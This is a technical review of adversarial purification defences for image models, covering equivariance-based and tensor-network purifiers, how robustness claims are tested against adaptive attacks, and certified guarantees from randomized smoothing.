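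An attacker with the weights of both the purifier and the model can bypass the basic version of the defence, as Naseer and colleagues acknowledge in the notes published with their code for *Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*. They suggest adding random noise to each image before purifying it. With this change, they report 63.0% accuracy on ImageNet under a ten-step white-box attack at 16/255, and 73.5% on clean images, compared with 78.3% for the classifier alone. They don't mention averaging gradients over the random noise. The attack also aimed for a randomly chosen class out of 1,000, which is much harder than causing any error.

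*Adversarial Purification through Representation Disentanglement* (2021), a later proposal in the same line, describes a self-supervised purifier that also needs a changing, "dynamic" version to resist white-box attacks. NRP's tests against such attacks cover only classification. Its detection and segmentation results all come from an attacker who didn't know about the purifier.

### Restoring the way features move with the image

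Mao and colleagues, several of whom had developed the contrastive purifier, use a property called equivariance. A network is equivariant to a transformation g, such as a flip, if transforming the image, running the network and undoing the transformation on the output gives the same result as running the network on the original image:

F(x) = g⁻¹( F( g(x) ) )

Suppose a segmentation model labels four pixels in a row as road, road, car and sky. It should label the mirrored row as sky, car, road and road, which matches the original when reversed. If an attack makes the model label the mirrored row as sky, road, road and road, the reversed labels differ from the original at the third pixel. Invariance instead requires the output to stay the same when the image is flipped, which makes sense for an object's name but not for its position.

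The purifier changes the image within a budget ε_v to increase the agreement, summed over K transformations:

Σᵢ cos( gᵢ⁻¹( F( gᵢ(x) ) ), F(x) )

F is the model's own features, so nothing needs training. Mao and colleagues use eight transformations: four size changes, two small rotations, a flip and a colour change. The purifier usually takes 20 signed gradient steps, with random noise that falls to zero by the end.

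Rotation prediction gives the purifier one loss for the whole image. Equivariance allows a separate comparison at each position, so a 100 by 100 feature map provides 10,000 constraints. An attacker has to satisfy all of them to leave the purifier nothing to correct, and so should have fewer harmful changes to choose from. Similarly, adding a second auxiliary loss in the linear illustration reduced the damage an attacker could do while keeping both losses at zero.

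However, the constraints are far from independent, because neighbouring positions in a feature map depend on many of the same pixels. A wrong answer can also satisfy all of them, as with label consistency. For instance, the model might mistake a car for road in every copy.

Mao and colleagues offer a theorem to support using many constraints. It extends the argument from information behind their contrastive purifier by giving each constraint its own hidden label Yⁱ. It keeps the earlier premises about the classifier and the classes, and now requires that

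I(Y; Yⁱ | Xₐ) > 0 and I(Y; Yⁱ | Xₐ, Yʲ) > 0 for i ≠ j

In words, each hidden label adds information about the true class Y beyond what the attacked image Xₐ provides, even when one of the other labels is already known. The theorem's conclusion is that every added constraint strictly raises the upper bound on accuracy and does not reduce the lower bound. The objections to the contrastive version apply here too.

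The premises also don't imply the conclusion for more than two constraints. Suppose two bits identify four classes. The first hidden label gives one bit, the second gives the other, and the third gives only whether the two bits differ. Each label adds information to any one of the others, as the theorem requires. But the first two together identify the class, so the third can't raise the bound. Such redundancy is likely to be common with thousands of overlapping constraints.

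The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. Mao and colleagues found that robustness rose as they used more of the available constraints. They also compared equivariance with an invariance loss that used the same transformations but averaged the features over all positions. For segmentation, the usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area that the prediction and the truth share divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the mIoU under a BPDA attack was 11.6 with equivariance and 6.8 with invariance. Keeping the positions separate made little difference on MS-COCO, where the scores were 18.7 and 17.1.

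The next table gives the main results for attacks of 4/255. PASCAL VOC is another collection of everyday photographs. The scores are accuracy for ImageNet, average precision for instance segmentation and mIoU for the rest.

| Data and model | No attack: without → with purifier | Attack, no purifier | PGD on the model alone, purified | BPDA on model and purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 51.5 → 49.3 | 26.5 | 32.2 | 30.4 |
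| Cityscapes, adversarially trained | 53.2 → 48.7 | 26.6 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Cityscapes, ordinary training | 58.3 → 38.0 | 1.3 | 30.8 | 11.6 |
| PASCAL VOC, ordinary training | 69.5 → 56.6 | 6.5 | 43.5 | 25.7 |
| MS-COCO, ordinary training | 63.0 → 44.7 | 2.6 | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| MS-COCO instance segmentation, ordinary training | 34.5 → 23.4 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 9.9 |

The purifier improved every score under attack, and the improvement persisted under BPDA. But the ordinarily trained models lost 11 to 20 points on clean images. One likely reason is the step size, which was twice the purification budget for the ordinarily trained semantic segmentation models. A step that large always moves a pixel value to one end of its permitted range. On Cityscapes, the purifier therefore changed almost every value by the full 6/255, whether or not the image had been attacked, although the attacker could change values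 by only 4/255.

The gain on adversarially trained models was smaller, and part of it came from noise. Without the purifier, adding random noise to ImageNet images raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 28.0%. On Cityscapes, the purifier gained 3.2 points under BPDA but lost 4.5 on clean images. A budget of 1/255 avoided the clean-image loss but gained only 0.4 points under attack.

Mao and colleagues ran BPDA for only ten steps, while the attack that broke SOAP took 1,000. They replaced the purifier's gradient with the identity and don't mention averaging over its random noise. On the adversarially trained Cityscapes model, BPDA did slightly less damage than PGD, which ignored the purifier, so taking the purifier into account didn't make the attack stronger. The reported scores are probably loose upper bounds on the defence's robustness.

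In another test, the attacker tried to make the Cityscapes model produce a particular false map of the scene. Without purification, the output scored 10.1 when compared with the true map and 68.0 with the attacker's. With purification, the scores under BPDA were 20.1 and 25.8. The purifier weakened the attack considerably, but the output was still closer to the attacker's map than to the true one.

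Restoring lost equivariance can't be the whole explanation for why the method works. On ImageNet, the average agreement score was 0.539 for clean images and 0.538 for attacked ones, so the attacks had removed practically no equivariance, yet the purifier still raised accuracy. On Cityscapes, the average score was 0.694 for clean images, 0.448 for attacked ones and 0.713 for purified ones. The purifier raised the score above its clean level, but segmentation remained much worse than on clean images.

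*Robust Perception through Equivariance* also describes purifying only images with low agreement, to reduce the drop in performance on clean images. It reports that this raised the clean score on Cityscapes from 38.0 to 51.1 and eliminated the drop for instance segmentation. It would also save time, since purifying an MS-COCO image took about 1.65 seconds, compared with 0.016 for segmentation alone. However, an attacker who kept the agreement high enough would avoid purification, and on ImageNet the average scores for clean and attacked images are so close that they would barely help a detector.

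The choice of transformations also depends on the task. On Cityscapes under attack, resizing alone gave a score of 26.0, while rotations of 90 degrees or more alone gave 8.6. Segmentation models are not equivariant to large rotations even on clean images. In *Improving Equivariance in State-of-the-Art Supervised Depth and Normal Predictors*, Zhong, Bhattad and colleagues (2023) had to add a training loss and an averaging procedure to make networks that predict depth and surface direction more equivariant to cropping and resizing. For surface directions, undoing a flip also requires reversing left and right in the predicted directions, because a wall that faces left in the original faces right in the mirror image.

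A developer might instead build equivariance into the network. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) takes this approach and reports better resistance to FGSM and PGD on CIFAR images. But if a network were exactly equivariant, its features would agree for every image, attacked or clean, so the purifier would have no gradient to follow. Exact equivariance may not stop ordinary attacks either. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) reports that a classifier designed to be unaffected by shifts resisted attacks that shift the image, and suggests that the protection is mainly against such shifts.

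### Rebuilding each image without a trained purifier

Tensor Network Purification (TNP) uses no trained network and no images other than the one it is cleaning. It compresses the image and replaces it with the reconstruction, on the theory that a suitable compressed form cannot store the attack.

TNP first enlarges the image to 256 by 256 pixels. Eight choices then identify any pixel: one of the image's four quarters, one of the four quarters within that, and so on. A tensor train gives a small matrix for each choice and multiplies them to get the pixel's value:

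x(i₁, …, i₈) = A¹(i₁) · A²(i₂) · … · A⁸(i₈)

The smaller the matrices, the less irregular detail they can hold. But the usual way to choose them is to make the reconstruction match the input as closely as possible, and a close enough match also reproduces the attack. Lin and colleagues therefore begin with a coarser image, made by averaging neighbouring pixels. If an attacker has changed four neighbouring values by +8, −8, +8 and −8, their average is unchanged. TNP compresses the coarse image, enlarges the result, and uses it to guide the full-sized reconstruction y by minimising

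‖x − (y + δ*)‖ + ‖P(y_coarse) − y‖

P(y_coarse) is the enlarged coarse reconstruction, so the second term keeps y close to it. In the first term, y has to match the input x only after δ* is added, a change of up to a tenth of the brightness range. TNP sets δ* at each step to maximise a loss based on structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. This is meant to stop y from copying the attacked image.

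Lin and colleagues justify the averaging with the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, averages of many independent random values tend towards a normal distribution, and compression handles normally distributed noise well. In their test on 512 ImageNet images, attacks looked closer to normally distributed as the images became coarser. But an attacker doesn't have to choose independent changes, and raising all four neighbouring values by 8 also raises their average by 8.

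The argument is also a poor fit for the experiments on small images. With the settings that Lin and colleagues report, TNP enlarges CIFAR images from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256, then halves each side once, to 128 by 128. The coarse version is still larger than the original, so the averaging can hardly cancel changes to neighbouring original pixels.

The next table compares TNP with other tensor methods on CIFAR-10, using a classifier with standard training and AutoAttack at 8/255. TNP is based on PuTT, a compression method.

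| Reconstruction method | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.73 | 0.00 |
| Tensor ring | 94.34 | 0.98 |
| Tensor train | 87.30 | 36.13 |
| Quantised tensor train | 84.57 | 51.56 |
| PuTT | 80.86 | 44.14 |
| TNP | 82.23 | 55.27 |

The tensor ring preserved nearly everything in the images, including the adversarial perturbation. The methods that lost more detail did better under attack. The quantised tensor train, which uses the same division into quarters as TNP but not the new objective, achieved most of TNP's gain. The 3.7-point difference between the two is small for a test on 512 images.

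TNP's results also vary with the classifier. With ResNet-50, another ordinarily trained classifier, TNP reached 73.2% accuracy under the same kind of attack and 88.3% on clean images. With an adversarially trained classifier, it raised robust accuracy from 67.73% to 72.85% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.99%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and attacks of 4/255, its robust accuracy was 42.77% and its clean accuracy was 65.43%.

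TNP's most convincing advantage is that it doesn't depend on a particular dataset. Lin and colleagues used DiffPure, with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, to purify CIFAR-100 images. Clean accuracy was only 38.09%, because the diffusion model tended to turn the images into members of the ten classes it had learned. TNP, which has no model to retrain, reached 62.30% with a classifier of the same design, though this was almost 20 points below the classifier's accuracy without purification.

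The evidence that TNP works regardless of the downstream task is much weaker. Besides classification, Lin and colleagues tested what they call denoising, comparing reconstructions with the original images. This measures the purifier's output, not the performance of another model that uses it. They report no detection or segmentation results, so it is unknown whether TNP's reconstructions keep the outlines that models for those tasks need.

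The robust accuracies are also uncertain. Lin and colleagues argue that TNP is harder to attack because it has no fixed parameters and its representation changes with each input. But its procedure is fixed, and an attacker can run it. The paper doesn't explain how the attacks obtained gradients through the reconstruction. One test required 200 attack steps with 20 samples at each, or 4,000 purifications per image. At the reported 12.4 seconds per purification, that would take almost 14 hours for one image and about ten months for 512, unless the software ran many purifications at once. If the attack used a shortcut, the reported robustness depends on how well the shortcut worked.

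### Signals for video and text

Naseer, Mao and Lin and their colleagues all tested still images. Other kinds of data would need different auxiliary signals. In a video, neighbouring frames usually show the same objects in slightly different places, so a purifier could look for inconsistent motion between frames. Such a purifier would suit a model that recognises objects, but it could hurt a model that detects sudden events, such as a fall, if it smoothed the movement away.

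Purifiers can change pixel values slightly, but words are discrete, so a text purifier would have to replace whole words, for instance by hiding each one and using a language model to predict it from the others. The conflict between tasks would remain. Changing an unusual spelling to a common one may help a model that judges whether a review is favourable, but it removes evidence that another model could use to identify the author. As evidence that test-time adaptation can help with language, *Robust Perception through Equivariance* cites a 2023 workshop paper by McDermott, Yang and Mao on making language models more robust.

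## How should a purifier meant for any task be tested?

A claim that a purifier works for "any" task is too vague to test. A developer can make it definite by naming a set of tasks T and promising a minimum score for each one:

E[ min over δ of Sₜ( Fₜ(π(x + δ)), yₜ ) ] ≥ rₜ, for every task t in T

Here π is the purifier, Fₜ is the model that does task t, yₜ is the correct output and Sₜ is the score on one image. The minimum is over every change δ within the perturbation budget, E is the average over images, and rₜ is the promised score. For a randomized purifier, Sₜ is the average over its random draws.

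The attacker may choose a different perturbation δ for each task. Some tests use a single perturbation that must fool all the models at once, but this is an easier test for the defence, because the perturbation that most harms a detector may do little to a classifier.

### The weakest task decides

Suppose a developer promises a score of at least 40 on every task, and the scores under attack are 60, 55 and 20. The average is 45, but the third score is below the promised minimum, and an attacker who can choose among the models will attack the one that scores 20. Adding an easy fourth task with a score of 85 would raise the average to 55 without improving the purifier.

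The average also mixes different metrics. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, report that 74% of the pixels in PASCAL VOC's validation images are background. A model that labelled every pixel as background would therefore have 74% pixel accuracy but a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of only about 3.5%, because it would score zero on the other 20 of the 21 classes. Detectors are scored by average precision, which is a different metric again, and depth estimation is usually scored by error, where lower is better.

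Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Classification* how differently one purifier can affect four tasks. Their purifier adds random noise to an image and removes it in one pass through a diffusion model. They placed it in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, with a separate output layer for each task. The retrieval task is to find other photographs of the same building. The table gives results for the smallest DINOv2 model under 50-step PGD with a budget of 3/255.

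| Purifier and attack | Classification, accuracy (%) | Segmentation, mIoU | Depth, error (lower is better) | Retrieval, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier, no attack | 94.89 | 79.26 | 0.55 | 84.46 |
| No purifier, PGD | 0.0 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 0.46 |
| Low noise, no attack | 95.54 | 79.03 | 0.58 | 83.82 |
| Low noise, PGD on the model alone | 46.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 81.66 |
| Low noise, PGD on model and purifier | 0.0 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 0.53 |
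| High noise, no attack | 80.60 | 61.30 | 0.79 | 62.03 |
| High noise, PGD on the model alone | 79.4 | 61.5 | 0.8 | 64.55 |
| High noise, PGD on model and purifier | 64.5 | 52.4 | 1.1 | 54.58 |

When the attack did not account for the low-noise purifier, retrieval kept 97% of its original score, but classification kept only about half. A developer who had tested only retrieval would have concluded that the purifier worked. When the attack did account for the purifier, performance collapsed on all four tasks.

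The high-noise purifier resisted attacks better but did more damage to clean images. The damage again varied by task. On the largest DINOv2 model, the purifier lowered classification accuracy by 14% of its original value and raised depth error by 57%.

For every task, PGD with high noise was the most damaging attack that Belousov and colleagues tried on the high-noise purifier. This contradicts their claim that attacks which include high noise at every step are ineffective against any defence. This PGD attack used only one random draw per step, so averaging over several draws might do more damage.

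### A grid with 72 cells

A purifier should also work with more than one model for each task. Four tasks, three models per task, two norms and three types of attack would require 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 tests. The attack types might be transfer attacks, black-box attacks and white-box attacks on the complete defence.

The three attack types search for the same worst case in different ways, so the tester should combine their results image by image. If two attacks each cause errors on a different 50 of 100 images, the robust accuracy is zero, but reporting the lower of the two accuracies would give 50%. Combining the attacks reduces the 72 tests to 24 scores, each of which has to reach the level promised for its task.

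Few research groups could run all these tests on a slow purifier. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) describes a standard attack on randomised defences that needs up to 4,000 forward and backward passes per image. Running it on one vision-language model protected by DiffPure would have taken 25 hours on an H800, a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, 72 tests would take 75 days. *F3* runs the attack with 20 steps rather than 100 and 10 random draws rather than 20, which cuts the number of passes to a tenth.

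Another common way to reduce computation is to test fewer images. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) uses 512 randomly chosen images for its attacks, as earlier work did. When robust accuracy is near 50%, a sample that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, so a gain of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* leaves one rival purifier out of its adaptive tests because each evaluation needs three diffusion passes, and assumes that it would behave like DiffPure. This assumption may be right, but the paper does not test it. A developer who cannot run every test can claim that a purifier works for fewer tasks, for example two instead of four, and test those properly.

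### How to test each cell

Croce and colleagues studied nine test-time defences, including SOAP, and found that none significantly improved on static defences. All nine papers overestimated robustness, four of the defences weakened a static model that was already robust, and every defence made classification slower.

Croce and colleagues' first recommendation, based on these failures, is to compare the complete defence with its static model. Without this comparison, a developer may credit the purifier with robustness that came from adversarial training. For example, Kang and colleagues reported 57.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with an added layer that solves a differential equation. In the re-evaluation, the adversarially trained network without this layer scored 53.9%, and the complete defence scored 52.2%.

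The original figure was too high partly because AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when it fails, a problem that also affected the tests of Mao and colleagues' contrastive purifier. Kang and colleagues' static model resisted AutoAttack on 53.9% of the images, so more than half of the images transferred from it were unaltered. The defence scored 60.9% on the transferred images, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used Auto-PGD and kept the altered images from failed attacks.

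Images from failed attacks are worth keeping because they can lie just short of the decision boundary, where a small change by the purifier may push them into the wrong class. When AutoAttack succeeds, it doesn't go on to make the wrong prediction more confident, so its images may be easy to repair, like those from Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool.

Running AutoAttack on the complete defence avoids the problem of transferred clean images, but the purifier's optimisation can still give it misleading gradients. Random purifiers need a different version of AutoAttack, which averages gradients over repeated runs. According to *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, that version uses two gradient attacks, so neither would help much if the purifier made the gradients useless.

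If a black-box attack such as RayS or Square (which uses only the model's class scores) does more damage than a gradient attack, the gradients are probably at fault. But black-box attacks can also be badly run. Alfarra and colleagues tested their anti-adversary defence with attacks that use only the predicted class and reported 86.0% accuracy, close to the 88.0% on clean images. The static model also scored 86.0%, which should have raised doubts about the attacks. RayS, with 10,000 queries per image, later lowered both figures to 66.6%.

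The main test should be a white-box attack on the complete defence. Croce and colleagues recommend Auto-PGD with several losses and restarts, using real gradients where possible. If the gradients vanish or don't exist, the tester should try BPDA with more than one approximation. For purifiers with many steps, *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes how to compute exact gradients within limited memory.

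A random purifier's gradient changes from run to run, so the tester should average it over many runs or fix the random numbers at each attack step. Croce and colleagues tried both methods on Mao and colleagues' contrastive purifier. They measured 58.4% accuracy with averaging and 56.4% with fixed random numbers, so hidden randomness accounted for about 2 points of the purifier's robustness.

An attack that takes the purifier into account should also do at least as much damage as one that ignores it. If it doesn't, the attack needs more work before the result can count in the purifier's favour.

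Each developer largely makes these decisions alone, because the best-known public ranking of robust classifiers, RobustBench, excludes models that optimise during use. It also excludes models that use randomness, which rules out most diffusion purifiers. No comparable ranking seems to accept test-time defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) describes purification as one of three common kinds of defence, but it measures how well AI systems can break defences on their own and doesn't rank the defences.

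### Segmentation needs its own attacks

Testers cannot simply reuse classification attacks for other tasks. Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 adversarially trained segmentation models, none with a purifier. They ran ten attacks on each image with a budget of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result.

Several published models trained on equal numbers of attacked and clean images turned out to have almost no robustness, although their developers had reported substantial robustness. One labelled 91.42% of pixels correctly on clean PASCAL VOC images and 0.00% under the combined attacks.

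The results depended heavily on the attack. On street scenes, another of these models had an mIoU of 49.63 without an attack, 45.29 under one older attack and 0.64 under one of Halmosi and colleagues' own. Keeping the worst result for each image lowered the mIoU to 0.02. A developer who tested with only the older attack would have thought the model almost fully robust.

Halmosi and Jelasity's *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) had already found some of these models vulnerable and attributed their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients. Attacks on the networks' internal features were crucial in exposing the weakness.

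The method of averaging can also hide failures. The usual mIoU adds up the pixels for each class over the whole dataset before dividing:

class-wise mIoU = (1/C) · Σ_c [ Σ_n TP_cn / Σ_n (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

For class c in image n, TP counts the pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, FP those it wrongly assigns to it and FN those it misses. C is the number of classes. Halmosi and colleagues also compute the ratio separately for each of the N images:

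image-wise mIoU = (1/(N·C)) · Σ_n Σ_c [ TP_cn / (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

Suppose a model perfectly labels a 9,000-pixel bird in one photograph, but an attack makes it completely miss a 100-pixel bird in another. The class-wise score for birds is 9,000/9,100, or 99%. The image-wise score is 50%, which better reflects that the model missed one of the two birds.

The strongest models in the study had this weakness. With background pixels left out, the attack lowered one model's pixel accuracy from 88.53% to 55.50%, but its image-wise mIoU fell much further, from 43.48 to 7.51. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the model is robust on large objects but not on small ones. This matters for self-driving cars because a distant pedestrian appears as a small object.

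Purifiers are harder still to test, because Halmosi and colleagues' attacks assume a differentiable model with no randomness. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), which introduced several of the ten attacks, leaves designing a black-box attack for segmentation to future work. It notes that adversarially trained models seldom have the misleading gradients that such an attack would help to detect, but purifiers often do. The attacks in these studies typically ran for 200 or 300 steps, whereas Mao and colleagues tested their equivariance purifier on segmentation with ten steps of BPDA.

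### Attacks that transfer between purifiers

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests whether keeping a purifier secret stops attackers from preparing for it. The attacker has full access to a different purifier but cannot see, query or compute gradients through the secret one. The attacker also has the classifier, because both purifiers feed the same ResNet-50. The perturbation budget is 4/255, and an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong classification.

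The attack ran PGD through a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, averaging the gradients over five runs. The resulting images succeeded against eight other purifiers, including blurring filters, JPEG compression and several diffusion methods, between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time. PGD on the classifier alone succeeded at most 33% of the time, and only about 5% of the time against some diffusion purifiers. The paper's headline average of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier. Without that case, the average is 79.5%.

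A few of these successes may be mistakes that the systems would have made without an attack. The paper says that every system classified its test images correctly before the attack, but it also lists accuracies of 87% to 98% for the purifiers on clean images. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall result.

When the substitute purifier was a simple averaging filter, attacks computed through it fooled DiffPure 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% when it was the fast diffusion purifier. A tester who reports a low transfer rate should therefore show that the substitute was a good one. Transfer tests should also include attacks computed on other purifiers, not just on the static model.

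The study didn't test purifiers with an unknown classifier or other tasks, so it provides little evidence about how attacks would transfer from a purified classifier to a purified detector. But if many models used the same purifier, an attacker who obtained one copy would have the exact purifier for all of them and would not need a substitute.

### Guarantees from random noise

These tests can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. Randomised smoothing provides a lower bound by proving for particular images that no attack within a certain distance can change the answer. Denoised smoothing applies this method to ordinary classifiers by adding a purifier.

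Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the purifier. Their defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, removes it in a single pass and classifies the result. It repeats this with fresh noise and returns the most frequent class. If that class has a probability p above one half, a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter guarantees that the answer stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

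R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. The theorem works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. Most of the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the probability of any class can change.

The defence can't compute p exactly, so it estimates a safe lower limit from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and 9,850 of 10,000 noisy copies are classified as "dog". If we allow a 0.1% chance of error, p is at least about 98.1%. This corresponds to about 2.07 standard deviations of a normal distribution, so the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 2.07, or 0.52. If the correct answer is "dog", the image counts as certified at a radius of 0.5.

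Certified accuracy is the share of images that the defence classifies correctly with a sufficiently large radius. Carlini and colleagues measured it on 1,000 ImageNet images, in percent:

| Noise σ | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
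| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros don't mean that an attack would always succeed, because with σ at 0.25, 10,000 samples can't establish a radius above about 0.8, even if all of them agree. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy on clean images, which was 88.6% for the classifier alone. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explores ways to avoid using a single noise level for every image.

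The guarantee holds against attackers who know everything about the purifier except the random noise it will draw, but it covers only small changes. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by 8/255 produces a total change with a Euclidean length of about 12.2, far beyond a radius of 0.5. An attacker who changed every value equally could change each by only about 0.33/255 and stay within that radius. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing from the certificate about the attacks of 4/255 or 8/255 used in most purifier tests.

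Certificates also take a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds to denoise and classify one ImageNet image on an A100 graphics processor, so 10,000 noisy copies would take about four hours. Their CIFAR-10 system processed 825 images a second, so the 100,000 copies they used there would take about two minutes. An ordinary prediction can use far fewer copies, perhaps ten, but it gives no useful radius for that image.

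The theorem treats the denoiser and the classifier as one function and makes no assumptions about either. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that the certificate therefore remains valid when a developer puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. Switching to a new classifier requires new certificates but no training.

Denoising still works better when the protected classifier is trained on denoised images, so the defence benefits from some dependence on the model it protects. For a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with σ at 0.25, this training raised Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) gets better certificates on ImageNet by updating only 1% of the classifier's parameters.

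The certificates don't carry over directly to every task. A segmentation model could take a vote on each pixel, but a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Allowing a 0.1% chance of error for each could produce about 50 false certificates per image, so a guarantee for the whole image would need a stricter error limit for each pixel and more samples. Depth estimation has no classes to vote on and would need a different theorem. Belousov and colleagues used the same kind of one-pass denoiser on four tasks, but they tested it with attacks, which provide no guarantee.
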